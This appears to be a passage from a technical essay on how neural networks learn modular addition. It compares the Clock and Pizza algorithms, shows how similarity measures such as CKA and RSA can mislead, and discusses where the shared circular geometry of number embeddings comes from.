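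Suppose a Clock and a Pizza use the same single frequency, and p is an odd prime. After the nonlinear layer, the Clock's hidden state for inputs a and b is u = (cos k(a + b), sin k(a + b)), and the Pizza's is g · u, where g = |cos(k(a − b)/2)|.

Because p is odd, each combination of a sum and a difference occurs exactly once among the p² input pairs. For every sum, g therefore takes the same p values and has the same average. When the Pizza's states are averaged over all pairs with the same sum, the averages form a smaller copy of the Clock's circle. CKA ignores overall size, so the CKA between the two circles is exactly 1.

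Now compare one state per pair. Let X hold the Clock's states and Y the Pizza's. The waves in u are uncorrelated with each other and have equal variance, which gives

XᵀX = (p²/2) · I, YᵀY = (p²/2) · mean(g²) · I and YᵀX = (p²/2) · mean(g) · I,

where I is the 2-by-2 table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Putting these into the formula for CKA leaves

CKA = mean(g)² / mean(g²).

The average of g² is exactly 1/2 and the average of g is close to 2/π, so CKA is about 8/π², or 0.81. For p = 59 it is 0.811.

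One step earlier, at the output of the attention layer, the CKA is 0. The Clock has computed the sum's position by then, but the Pizza has computed only the midpoint. Each of the midpoint's coordinates is a wave in a plus a wave in b. Over all pairs, these coordinates are uncorrelated with waves in a + b. At the embeddings, where both methods have the same circle, the CKA is 1. The same two procedures can therefore score 0, 0.81 or 1, depending on the layer and on whether the researcher averages first.

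The companion circle, with half the weight as in the clock-face example, narrows the gap further by raising the score after the nonlinear layer from 0.81 to about 0.98. A researcher who looked only at the states after this layer would have little chance of telling this Pizza from a Clock. All these values describe ideal states with one answer frequency, and trained networks would add noise and more frequencies.

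### The approximate Chinese remainder theorem

McCracken and colleagues argue that Clocks and Pizzas are two versions of a single, more abstract procedure, which they name after the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows it down to 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both sets. Each of these equally spaced sets is called a coset, and because 91 = 7 × 13, one coset of each spacing is enough to identify any answer modulo 91.

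A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to use in this way, so McCracken and colleagues define an approximate coset, a stretch of neighbouring numbers on the circle for a given frequency. Modulo 59, neighbours on the circle of frequency 17 differ by 7, because 17 × 7 = 119 = 2 × 59 + 1. The numbers within two steps of 0 are 45, 52, 0, 7 and 14. On the circle of frequency 3, neighbours differ by 20, and those within two steps of 0 are 19, 39, 0, 20 and 40. The two stretches share only 0. A network with several frequencies can likewise find the one answer that is near the right place on every circle.

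The networks do this with what McCracken and colleagues call simple neurons. Before the step that sets negative values to zero, such a neuron computes

cos(ka + φ) + cos(kb + ψ),

a wave in a plus a wave in b, with two phases φ and ψ that can differ from neuron to neuron. Its output weight for each answer c is proportional to cos(kc + φ + ψ).

They tested this form on transformers and on plain networks without attention, with one to four layers of neurons. For each of many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, they trained ten networks and replaced the neurons with waves fitted to them. Accuracy stayed at 100% over a large part of this range. Waves in a and waves in b were enough for every layer of the plain networks and for the first layer of the transformers. Later transformer layers also needed waves in a + b. The fit in the first layer improved as network width increased from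 512 to 16,384 neurons.

The replacement test is good evidence for the simple neurons, because the network has to keep working when the fitted formula replaces its neurons. There is less evidence for the link to the remainder theorem. If training tended towards cosets, frequencies that give exact cosets should be more common when p is composite. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in all their designs with p = 66. But with p = 91, the frequencies in networks trained from 100,000 seeds were spread evenly, and they say this led them to approximate cosets.

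The definition is also very permissive. A stretch can be as long as the whole circle, and McCracken and colleagues note in their proof that any sinusoidal function meets the condition. A simple neuron can respond to about half of all numbers, so it rules out few answers by itself. The network adds up graded scores from several circles, so calling this an intersection of sets is partly a metaphor. The evidence supports the claims that the neurons compute waves, that the network relies on a few frequencies, and that each neuron's output phase matches its input phases.

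McCracken and colleagues allow that Clock and Pizza may differ in some ways, and that very different circuits could carry out the abstract algorithm they describe. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the circuits are the same too.

### Discs and doughnuts

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues group a network's neurons by frequency and study the shape that each group's inputs form over all pairs (a, b). They prove that the shape is a flat disc, the same one that the Pizza's midpoints form, if every neuron in the group has equal phases (φ = ψ). If the two phases vary independently, the shape is a torus, the surface of a doughnut, in four dimensions. One circle of the torus gives the position of a and another gives the position of b. A Clock would put all pairs on a single circle at this point in the network, because the attention layer would already have computed the sum.

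They then examined the two networks Zhong and colleagues published as examples of Clock and Pizza. For the group they plotted in each network, two dimensions contained more than 99% of the variance, and the pairs formed a disc. So the standard example of a Clock looked like a Pizza at the layer where the accounts should differ most. The Clock network's neurons also responded most strongly to pairs in which a and b were close together on the circle, which Zhong and colleagues had taken as a sign of a Pizza.

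To see whether this holds more widely, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of four designs, according to their appendix. Two designs were transformers, one with constant attention and one with ordinary attention. The other two, the adding and concatenating designs, have no attention. For each neuron, the researchers recorded the pair (a, b) that produced the greatest response. In the adding design and both transformers, these pairs clustered around a = b, a sign of equal phases. In the concatenating design, they were spread widely.

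They compared these distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. It was 0.02 to 0.03 between the two kinds of transformer, depending on the calculation, and 0.26 to 0.29 between the adding and concatenating designs. The small difference between the transformers was statistically significant, so their phases are similar but not identical.

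A third test identified shapes by counting their holes. A disc has none, a circle has one, and a torus has two separate loops and an enclosed hollow. In 100 networks of each design and depth, the first layer mostly formed discs in the adding design and both transformers, and tori in the concatenating design. Later layers formed discs or circles. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues warn that the method has trouble detecting small holes. In the cases they checked by hand, logits that had appeared to form discs actually formed rings.

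From this they conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally. The support for this conclusion comes from the discs in trained networks and from the replacement tests. Their theorem adds little because it assumes simple neurons, and a wave in a plus a wave in b can never equal a wave in a + b, so this assumption already excludes the Clock.

The shapes are also limited evidence for a single algorithm. Any linear mixture of a circle for a and a circle for b is a flattened torus, so every network with circular embeddings and a linear step before its neurons fits the description. Flattening can lose information, because every pair has its own point on the torus but all six opposite pairs fall on the centre of the clock face's disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the disc and torus as one class, although their own count of holes distinguishes them.

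### One kind of neuron, different phases

The formula for simple neurons explains more of the disagreement than the shapes do. When the phases φ and ψ are equal, the output phase φ + ψ becomes 2φ, which is the phase doubling that Yip and colleagues found. Their integral turns this doubling into Pizza logits.

Suppose φ and ψ are independent and both cover the circle evenly. Changing a has the same effect as shifting φ in every neuron, and changing b has the same effect as shifting ψ. Because the network has neurons with every combination of phases, their total depends only on how far c is from a + b, and it equals a positive constant times cos(k(a + b − c)). These are the Clock's logits, without the Pizza's factor, although the network has no step that multiplies the coordinates of a and b.

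So Clock-like logits are weak evidence that a network uses the Clock's procedure. The concatenating design has no attention layer, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that it had low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance, which would classify it as a Clock. The adding design was at the opposite extreme. They conclude that the two measures mainly detect whether neurons have equal phases.

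The two kinds of transformer still differ considerably in gradient symmetricity, though. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues computed it for all 59³ combinations of inputs and answers and found a discrepancy of 0.78 between the transformers, which their table labels a very strong difference. The discrepancy for distance irrelevance was 0.21. Individual networks of the two kinds overlap on both measures, so neither measure always separates them. In an appendix, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also conclude from these measures that both transformers are "far from vector addition", which is hard to reconcile with the discs that the same designs form.

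Part of the difference comes from the attention layer. In transformers with ordinary attention, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found some neurons whose inputs contained a wave in a + b as well as separate waves in a and b. They describe attention as a nonlinearity too weak to produce the a + b wave in every neuron. These networks therefore seem to do some of the multiplication that the Clock requires, but most of the variance comes from the separate waves in a and b.

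This small part may still matter. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in their ordinary-attention network, accuracy did not fall for nearly opposite pairs, even though a pure disc gives such pairs almost no signal. Small differences between the phases may make up for this, or the waves in a + b may. To find out, one could delete those waves from that network and repeat the test with one circle.

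### At what level is it one algorithm?

The answer changes with the amount of detail in the description:

| Description | Constant attention | Ordinary attention | Concatenated embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles of a few frequencies jointly pick out the sum | yes | yes | yes |
| Phases of the first neurons | nearly equal | nearly equal, slightly more spread | widely spread |
| Shape of the first neurons' inputs | mostly disc | mostly disc | torus |
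| Waves in a + b before the first neurons | no | in some neurons | no |

At the level of the first row, the networks learn one algorithm, and the evidence for this is strong. McCracken and colleagues showed across many settings that networks keep working when their neurons are replaced by waves of a few frequencies. At the level of phases, the networks learn one family of methods with at least two distinct members. The concatenating design is near one end of this family, and constant attention is near the other. Ordinary attention is much closer to the Pizza than Zhong and colleagues believed, with some multiplication added. It had been the best example of the pure Clock, in which attention computes the sum's position before any neuron acts, but it no longer qualifies as one.

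Part of the dispute is therefore about which level of description the word "algorithm" refers to. Zhong and colleagues use it for the operations on each circle, while McCracken and colleagues use it for the strategy of the whole network. In an appendix, McCracken and colleagues refer to the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated what problem a system solves, how it solves it and what physical parts it uses. They place their abstract algorithm at the first of these levels. On that reading, it is compatible with several algorithms at the second level.

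The shared description is enough to explain why a network needs several frequencies, but predicting what happens when the network loses all but one of its circles also requires knowing the phases. A network with equal phases will fail mainly on nearly opposite pairs, while there is no reason to expect one with independent phases to fail on those pairs in particular.

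## Can two networks share hidden geometry and compute the answer differently?

Clocks and Pizzas both work with waves on circles, but networks with the same circles don't have to use related methods. For example, one can build a lookup table whose hidden states at one layer are identical to those of a network that adds angles.

### A table that stores points on a circle

Let the adding network be a Clock with p = 113 and a single circle of frequency 1. Its output directions are the positions of the 113 answers on that circle.

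The table network has one neuron for each of the 12,769 pairs (a, b). It receives each number as a list with a 1 in that number's position and 0 everywhere else. The neuron for 3 + 5 adds the entry for 3 in the first list to the entry for 5 in the second, subtracts 1, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. It outputs 1 for 3 + 5 and 0 for every other pair. Its two outgoing weights are the coordinates of 8 on the circle. The neuron for 5 + 3 stores the same two coordinates separately. The output directions are the same as in the adding network.

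At the layer that holds the position of the sum, the two networks have identical hidden states for every pair. RSA, CKA and CCA all give 1, and the Procrustes distance is 0. Any decoder fitted to one network works on the other. Replacing this hidden state with one from another run also has the same effect in both networks, because their later layers are identical.

The networks differ greatly one layer earlier. The table's neurons put every pair at the same distance from every other pair, and the CKA between them and the adding network's two input circles is about 0.02. A researcher who compares only the last hidden layers would miss this difference. Even a low CKA score would not prove that the algorithms differ, as the doubled copy showed.

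Held-out sums can distinguish the networks if the table is incomplete. Suppose the table has neurons for only a random 30% of the pairs. For any other pair, no neuron responds, the hidden state is (0, 0), and all 113 answers get the same logit, while the adding network still gets the sum right. The CKA is 1 on the stored pairs and about 0.3 on all pairs. If the table is complete, there are no held-out sums, and no test of the answers can tell the two networks apart.

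Even then, we can tell the networks apart by changing them. If we overwrite the coordinates stored for 3 + 5 with those of 9, the table network answers 9 to that sum and still gets the other 12,768 right, including 5 + 3. The adding network has no part that serves only one pair. If we give 3 the coordinates of 4, it gets all 225 sums that contain a 3 wrong.

### Counting independent changes

*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičar, 2026) expresses this difference as a count. It starts from an implementation chart, which specifies the small changes to the logits that an implementation permits around a fixed set of predictions. The chart for a lookup table allows the logits for each pair to change separately, while the chart for a shared rule requires every change to treat all pairs alike.

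Both charts start from the same softened predictions, which give the correct answer most of the probability and divide the rest equally among the wrong ones. In the experiments with p = 5, the correct answer gets about 83% and each wrong answer about 4%.

Each input pair has p logits, but adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only p − 1 independent changes matter. A lookup table covers p² pairs and therefore allows p²(p − 1) independent changes. Under the shared rule, the logit of an answer y depends only on the difference y − (a + b) modulo p. This difference has p possible values, and adding the same number to every logit again has no effect, so p − 1 independent changes remain. With p = 5, the table allows 100 independent changes and the rule allows 4. With p = 113, the counts are 1,430,128 and 112.

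Lžičar proves a general formula for such counts using orbits, which are sets of cases that a symmetry turns into one another. In modular addition, adding s to a, t to b and s + t to the answer y keeps y equally far from the correct sum. With p = 5, for example, adding 1 to both inputs and 2 to the answer turns 1 + 2 = 3 into 2 + 3 = 0. The 125 combinations of a, b and y fall into five orbits of 25, one for each distance from the correct sum. The 25 input pairs form a single orbit because we can shift any pair into any other. The number of independent changes is the number of orbits of combinations minus the number of orbits of inputs, or 5 − 1 = 4. Without symmetry, each case is its own orbit, so the number is 125 − 25 = 100.

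The formula also covers intermediate methods. Suppose a table stores 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as a single entry. With p = 5, there are 15 orbits of inputs and 75 orbits of combinations, which leaves 60 independent changes.

The constructed networks have less freedom than these charts because their logits depend only on a point in a plane. With p = 5, the table can move each of 25 points in two directions, for a total of 50 independent changes. A shared change can only turn or stretch the whole circle, for a total of 2. The ratio is still p², or 25, although the two networks have identical hidden states.

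A related count measures what Lžičar calls influence. For each pair, one change to the adjustable numbers would improve the answer fastest, and the count is how many of these changes are independent. The table with p = 5 has 25, because each pair has its own entries. The shared rule has 1, because the same change works fastest for every pair. These figures describe the idealised charts, not trained networks.

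### What the count shows in a trained network

Lžičar also trained networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons on all pairs modulo 5, 7 and 11, and all of them reached 100% accuracy. To count the independent changes, Lžičar calculated how every logit responds to a small change in every parameter. The counts were 100, 294 and 1,210, the same as for a lookup table. When Lžičar kept only the part of each response that treats all pairs alike, the counts for the same networks were 4, 6 and 10. Separate networks whose design forces them to use one shared rule also had counts of 4, 6 and 10.

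Lžičar checked untrained networks for p = 5 and p = 7, and they gave the same counts as trained ones. The counts therefore reflect the network's design and the choice of permitted changes, not the rule it learned, so they don't show that the ordinary networks had learned lookup tables. For example, a network that first adds the embeddings of a and b always treats a + b and b + a alike, so with p = 5 its count can't exceed 60, whether or not it has been trained.

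A tiny departure from a shared rule can also raise the exact count sharply, so Lžičar suggests looking at how strong the independent responses are. In a network built to follow a shared rule almost exactly, with p = 7, the sixth strongest response had a value of 0.15 and the seventh 0.000014. Such a drop after p − 1 responses would fit a shared rule but would not prove one, since other restrictions on a network could produce a drop in the same place.

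To choose between charts, a researcher needs evidence from another intervention. Lžičar tested this on transformers made with Tracr, a tool that converts a written program into network weights, so the algorithm is known. The program detected the letter a followed by b. At four intermediate steps, Lžičar removed the two hidden directions that the program uses and compared how well different pairs of directions predicted the effect on held-out sequences. The correct pair predicted it almost perfectly. The other pairs named in the program had relative errors of at least 0.67, and the best of 500 random pairs had errors between 0.009 and 0.058.

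At the final output, all 500 random pairs did as well as the correct one. When Lžičar let each candidate mix its two directions freely, the correct pair also lost its advantage at three of the four intermediate steps. So the method can confirm a specific hypothesis about a network's internals, but here the hypothesis came from the program. Nobody has yet used the method to find out which rule a trained addition network follows.

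### When geometry and function come apart

The table is an artificial case, so it matters how much freedom training leaves. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, answer this for a simple network that multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W₁ to get the hidden state, then multiplies the hidden state by a second matrix W₂ to get the output. The network has no step that sets negative values to zero.

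If we multiply the hidden state by any invertible table Q and the output weights by its inverse, the two changes cancel:

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x.

The outputs stay the same while the hidden states rotate, stretch or shear. We can also keep W₁ and change W₂, which changes the outputs but not the hidden states. For example, if the hidden states are arranged in a circle by sum, we could give each answer the output direction of the number before it. The network would then answer every sum one too high.

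Braun and colleagues derive all the weights that solve a given task with the smallest possible error. Among many of these solutions, the hidden states can have almost any geometry. In one example, the hidden states of the training items form the outline of an elephant, though the task is to place the items in a hierarchy.

They then ask which additional requirements would restrict the geometry. Robustness to noise in the weights does. For example, suppose that a hidden value and the weight that multiplies it both have size 1. With suitably scaled noise, the expected extra error grows with the sum of their squares, which is 2. If the hidden value is ten times larger and the weight ten times smaller, the output is unchanged but the sum rises to 100.01. Good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs don't restrict the geometry, because both depend only on the product W₂W₁,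 and different pairs of W₁ and W₂ can have the same product.

Keeping the weights small has a similar effect. If the sum of all squared weights is as small as the task allows, the hidden geometry is fixed apart from rotations and reflections. The same is true if the hidden states and output weights are together as small as possible, but the resulting geometry is usually different. So two networks that compute the same function can get an imperfect RSA score if one meets the first condition and the other meets the second.

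Braun and colleagues found similar freedom in networks that do set negative values to zero. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then adjusted its weights so that its hidden states for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The adjusted network still classified every training image as the same digit as before. In a separate test, they added or rescaled neurons in ways that left the outputs unchanged. Most of these altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals when the researchers added noise to the weights. Because the researchers altered the networks deliberately, these results show which geometries are possible, not which ones training produces.

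Most experiments on modular addition use weight decay, which favours small weights and might therefore give their networks a common geometry. The linear proof doesn't establish that it does, because a linear network can't do modular addition if a and b are each encoded as a list with a single 1. Its logit for an answer c is one number that depends on a and c plus another that depends on b and c. Summing the logits of the correct answers a + b over all pairs includes each of these numbers exactly once, and so does summing the logits of the wrong answers a + b + 1. The two sums are equal, so the correct answer can't have the higher logit for every pair.

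The doubled copy of Nanda and colleagues' network has the same weights as the original in a different order, so the two networks have the same sum of squared weights and, over all pairs, are equally robust to noise in the weights. But their circles have no frequency in common. Keeping the weights small therefore does not determine which frequencies a network uses. Braun and colleagues' proof applies to networks with exactly the same outputs, while the original and the copy give the same answers but different logits to wrong answers. Weight decay may still limit how a network stretches or duplicates its circles once its frequencies are set.

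### Networks that see different things

Outside arithmetic, trained networks can have similar geometry even when they use entirely different information. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) trained one image classifier on ordinary photographs from ten categories, such as dogs and ships. They trained other classifiers on copies of the photographs in which they had changed a single pixel, whose location indicated the category.

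The classifiers trained on altered images relied completely on this pixel. Their accuracy was perfect when it was present and close to chance when it was absent. The ordinary classifier did equally well with or without the pixel.

In one version, the researchers chose ten pixel locations so that the distances between them resembled those between categories in the ordinary classifier's hidden states. On images with the pixel, the RSA score between this pixel-reading classifier and the ordinary one was about as high as between two ordinary classifiers. The score was much lower when the pixel arrangement was unrelated to the ordinary classifier's geometry, and it was also low on images without the pixel. So the high score depended on the images used, just as the incomplete table matches the adding network perfectly on stored pairs but poorly overall.

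Dujmović and colleagues found the same effect in comparisons with brains. Classifiers that relied on a small patch matched recordings from macaque visual cortex as well as classifiers trained on ordinary images did, provided that the patches were in suitable places. The researchers used the target's geometry to place these patches, which makes a match much easier to obtain. In a final experiment with human brain data, they placed single pixels using only the hierarchy of the categories, with the pixels for animate things close together and those for inanimate things elsewhere. The network that relied on these pixels again matched the brain data as well as an ordinary network did.

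These experiments show that a high score can come from an unrelated feature of the images, but not that this happened in any earlier comparison. Dujmović and colleagues say that showing it did would require finding the feature responsible, and they don't object to using RSA to compare specific hypotheses. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) claims more broadly that standard alignment measures can't distinguish networks that share circuits from networks that only have the same combined output.

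Addition leaves less room for this kind of mismatch. An image classifier can rely on the pixel and ignore the dog, but any network that adds correctly has to use both numbers. Networks can still differ in how they combine them. A researcher can test an image classifier on images with the pixel removed, but once all p² pairs have been tested, an addition network has no new inputs left to try, so an experiment has to change the network instead.

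### Contravariance: do hard tasks force networks to align?

*Contravariance Theory* argues the opposite, starting from the idea that fewer networks of a given size can solve a harder task, so those that can must be more alike. It supports this idea with theorems about networks without redundant neurons.

The argument is clearest for neurons that output zero when their weighted sum is negative. The output of such a neuron bends where the sum crosses zero, and an invertible linear map can't remove that bend or move it to other inputs. So if invertible linear maps relate the two networks' values both just before these neurons act and one layer later, the bends in the two networks must coincide. Each neuron in one network must then have a matching neuron in the other that computes the same thing apart from scale.

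Another theorem shows that if two networks match linearly at the last layer alone, the neurons in the layer before must match too, and so on back through the network. If this applied to addition, a researcher could infer a great deal from similar final states, and the table and the adding network couldn't both exist.

The theorems rest on several assumptions:

- No layer contains redundant neurons.
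- The inputs take each neuron to both sides of its bend, and the next layer uses its output.
- The networks match linearly at the last layer under comparison.
- The weights don't fall into a set of rare exceptions, which has probability zero if all weight values are equally likely.

The inputs also have to cover a continuous region, so that some lie arbitrarily close to each bend on both sides. Addition fails this condition because it has only p² separate inputs. Two networks can give the same answers on all of these inputs and still behave differently between them. For example, suppose the first number were a blend of half 3 and half 4 and the second a blend of half 5 and half 6, which never happens in the task. No neuron in the table would respond, since each would compute at most ½ + ½ − 1 = 0, but the adding network would produce a point in the direction of 9.

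Trained addition networks often violate the theorem's assumption about the last layer as well. If two networks have no frequency in common, their logits are made of unrelated waves, and neither set of logits is a linear function of the other. The theorem then doesn't apply, even if the networks give the same answers. Chughtai and colleagues found that the frequencies a network learns are arbitrary, so such pairs should be common.

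It is also doubtful that trained addition networks lack redundant neurons. In Yip and colleagues' main network, many of the 512 neurons helped to approximate the same wave. These neurons aren't exact copies, but the task may not need all of them. For networks that already match linearly in two adjacent layers, the theorem guarantees partners only for as many neurons as the task requires. If 50 were enough, for example, fewer than 10% of the 512 neurons would be guaranteed partners. It is also unclear whether training avoids the exceptional weights, because it produces special patterns in addition networks, such as output phases that equal the sum of the input phases.

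Duplicated features can lower CKA almost to 0 even when two networks are aligned in the sense of the theory. *Contravariance Theory* gives the example of two networks that use the same two features, which are uncorrelated and equally strong. One has M copies of the first feature and one of the second, while the other has one copy of the first and M of the second. Each network divides the outgoing weights among the copies, so both compute exactly the same function, and an invertible linear map turns one set of hidden states into the other. The CKA between them is

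2M/(M² + 1),

which is 1 for M = 1, about 0.20 for M = 10 and 0.02 for M = 100. CCA stays at 1, and CKA returns to 1 if one removes the duplicates first. In addition networks, something similar could happen when two networks use the same frequencies but devote different numbers of neurons to each.

The paper treats the lack of redundancy as an open empirical question. It argues that large networks probably use a substantial share of their neurons, since performance keeps improving with size. It proposes measuring that share by narrowing layers or removing neurons. It also advises neuroscientists to prefer complex, natural tasks because simple ones are more likely to have many different solutions. Modular addition is a simple task, so finding several methods for it would not count against the theory, and the theory's guarantee does not extend to similar geometry in addition networks.

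## How much of the similarity comes from the data?

The task does not force two addition networks into the same geometry, so the similarity that researchers often find needs another explanation. The data could explain it in two ways. Networks trained on the same examples may have learned the same patterns, whether or not those patterns help with addition. Researchers also compare networks on the same inputs, and very regular inputs can make hidden states look alike even if the networks were trained on different examples.

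### Number embeddings in language models

Language models from different companies have similar embeddings for numbers. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families, using the tokens for the numbers 0 to 999. For every pair of models, the RSA score was higher for numbers than for 1,000 random word pieces, although some Phi models matched the others less well. When the researchers split the number embeddings into waves, the 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all eight models.

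Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found some of the same waves without using a network, by counting how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in a large collection of web text. Patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers stand out in the counts, presumably because people write round numbers more often. The same periods stand out in the number embeddings of transformers, of language models without attention, and of older word-embedding methods such as GloVe, which learn only from which words occur near each other.

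Any system that learns how common each number is could therefore acquire these peaks. Random word pieces are a weak baseline for testing this because they have no natural order in which their counts could rise and fall. A better baseline would be the RSA score between a model trained on ordinary text and one trained on text with randomly replaced numbers. Fu and colleagues trained both kinds of model, but compared them by their waves and by what a decoder could read from them, rather than by RSA score.

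### A peak does not separate the remainders

A peak at period 10 suggests that a network groups numbers by their last digit, which is the remainder after division by 10. Fu and colleagues show that it need not. Suppose we sort N numbers into T equal classes by their remainder after division by T. Let μ_r be the average embedding of the class with remainder r, and μ the average of all embeddings. The total strength of the waves that repeat every T numbers is

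Φ_T = (N/T) · Σ_r ‖μ_r − μ‖².

Φ_T depends only on how far apart the class averages are, not on how far individual numbers stray from them. According to the theorem, no linear decoder can identify the remainder better than guessing if Φ_T is 0, but Φ_T can be arbitrarily large even when the best linear decoder barely beats guessing.

The ordinary number line illustrates the second part. If the embedding of each n from 0 to 999 is just n, then Φ₁₀ is 8,250. A linear decoder for the last digit can only cut the line into ten stretches, one per digit, and each stretch contains every last digit about equally often. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed 10.9%, compared with 10% for guessing.

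The number line, however, has no visible peak at period 10, because its waves weaken smoothly as the period gets shorter. There is a peak if the embedding of n is the last digit of n plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10. The wave of period 10 is about 27 times as strong as its neighbours, but even the best decoder gets only about 14% of last digits right.

The first part of the theorem holds for logistic regression, the decoder that Fu and colleagues mainly used, but not for every decoder. When the class averages coincide, the best fit in logistic regression gives every input a weight of zero. But suppose 0 and 2 have the embeddings −1 and 1, while 1 and 3 both have the embedding 0. The even and odd numbers have the same average, so Φ₂ is 0, yet a decoder that answers "even" above 0.5 and "odd" below it gets three of the four right.

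The theorem doesn't apply directly to addition modulo 113, because 113 is prime and so the numbers can't be sorted into equal classes by remainder. But the same caution applies to a plot of frequencies from a network trained on this task, since the plot doesn't show how much other variation there is besides each wave.

### Which parts of the text matter

To find out what separates the classes, Fu and colleagues trained transformers with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of text, removing different kinds of information from the text. They then measured how well a linear decoder could read a number's last digit from its embedding. Their score, κ, is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect accuracy. With unaltered text, κ was 85.4, which means the decoder got about 87% of digits right.

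| Change to the training text | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers can influence each other | 77.2 |
| Network sees 64 tokens at a time | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers can influence each other | 53.0 |
| Network sees 8 tokens at a time | 51.7 |
| Numbers cannot influence each other | 45.0 |
| Network sees 2 tokens at a time | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced by a run of numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
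| Numbers replaced at random, keeping their overall frequencies | about 0 |

The peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 were nearly the same in every case, so the frequency of each number is enough to produce them. Separating the last digits, however, requires information about which words and numbers occur together, and no single source of this information accounts for the whole score.

The scores also depend on the decoder. On unaltered text, κ was only 63.5 for the remainder after division by 5, although the last digit determines this remainder. A linear decoder has to put the last digits 2 and 7 in the same class, which is difficult if their representations lie far apart. A low score can therefore mean that the information is present but hard for a linear decoder to extract.

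Fu and colleagues also trained other designs on the same text. With one training procedure, κ for the last digit was 85.4 for the transformer, 77.8 for Gated DeltaNet and 76.7 for Mamba-2, two recent designs that keep a running summary of the text. With another procedure, the scores were 72.1, 69.7 and 80.1, respectively. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored close to 0, although its waves of period 10 were stronger than the transformer's. Adding connections that carry each layer's input past the layer raised the LSTM's score to 39. So the same data gave all these designs similar peaks, but how well the digits were separated also depended on the design and the training procedure.

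The separation may matter for arithmetic. When Fu and colleagues trained two of their transformers further on six-digit and nine-digit sums, the one first trained on unaltered text improved much faster than the one first trained on text with random numbers. But randomizing the numbers also removes everything else that text conveys about them, so the faster learning may have another cause.

### Networks trained only on sums

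Networks can also acquire these periods without any ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, which the tokenizer splits into groups of up to three digits. Each group of the answer is

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000,

so the network has to solve an addition problem modulo 1000 at every position. The networks also used the same weights for embeddings and output directions, so any pressure on the output directions acted on the embeddings too. With both training procedures, the networks had sharp peaks, and a linear decoder read the remainders for 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly.

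The results changed when every number, including the answer, was below 1,000 and written as a single token. The peaks varied with the training procedure and the seed, and the decoder stayed near chance. With one procedure, the network learned to solve unseen sums from one seed but not from the other. All these networks trained on the same set of about 500,000 sums, so sharing examples isn't enough to produce similar geometry. The comparison is imperfect, though, because some of the differences are between a network that learned to add and one that didn't.

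The periods also depend on how the numbers are written. For six-digit sums in base 10, the decoder could read the remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10, while in base 15 it could read those modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies and the decoder did no better than chance. Fu and colleagues point out that addition modulo 10 splits into separate problems modulo 2 and 5, and addition modulo 15 into problems modulo 3 and 5, but addition modulo 16 doesn't split in this way. Three bases are too few to establish this explanation. Still, they show that two decimal adders can share the periods 2, 5 and 10 because both work in base 10, so we can't infer from those periods how either one adds.

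### Circles from symmetry alone

The inputs used in a comparison can produce circles too. Suppose we record one hidden state per sum, and the dot product of the states for s and t depends only on their difference modulo p. Call it C(s − t). Then a wave of any frequency f satisfies

Σ_t C(s − t) cos(2πft/p) = λ_f cos(2πfs/p), where λ_f = Σ_d C(d) cos(2πfd/p).

This follows from replacing t by s − d and expanding the cosine. The terms with sin(2πfd/p) cancel because C(d) = C(−d). The same equation holds for sines, so the sines and cosines are the principal components, the directions in which the hidden states vary independently, ordered by how much they vary. Each sine and cosine pair forms a circle of radius √(2λ_f/p), or vanishes if λ_f is 0. *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (2024) includes a similar proof for images, where the covariance between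 two pixels depends only on their distance.

The proof doesn't depend on how the network computes the sum. For example, a lookup table for addition modulo 12 could represent each answer s by switching on two of twelve neurons, number s and the next one round. The dot product of two representations is then 2 for the same answer, 1 for neighbouring answers and 0 otherwise. The formula gives λ₁ = 3.73, λ₂ = 3 and smaller values for higher frequencies. The first two principal components therefore arrange the answers in a perfect clock face and account for 37% of the variance. Although the table doesn't add angles, its CKA with a Clock of frequency 1 is 0.71.

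Language models probably acquire their circle of months in a similar way. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) proves that simple word embeddings form circles if the rate at which two months occur together, relative to how common each is, depends only on the time between them. Training these embeddings uses word counts and does not require working out which month comes five months after November. The circle largely survived when the researchers removed every sentence that mentions two months. They attribute this to the many other words whose use varies with the season, which also indicate where a month belongs in the year. Numbers similarly keep some of their structure, since Fu and colleagues' decoder still scored 45.0 when numbers could not influence each other.

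Researchers can check how closely a set of hidden states follows this symmetry by replacing each dot product with the average for all pairs with the same difference. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) found in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* that such averages explained 87% of the variation in how often months occur together in Wikipedia text. For an addition network, a high percentage would mean that we should expect circles whatever method the network uses.

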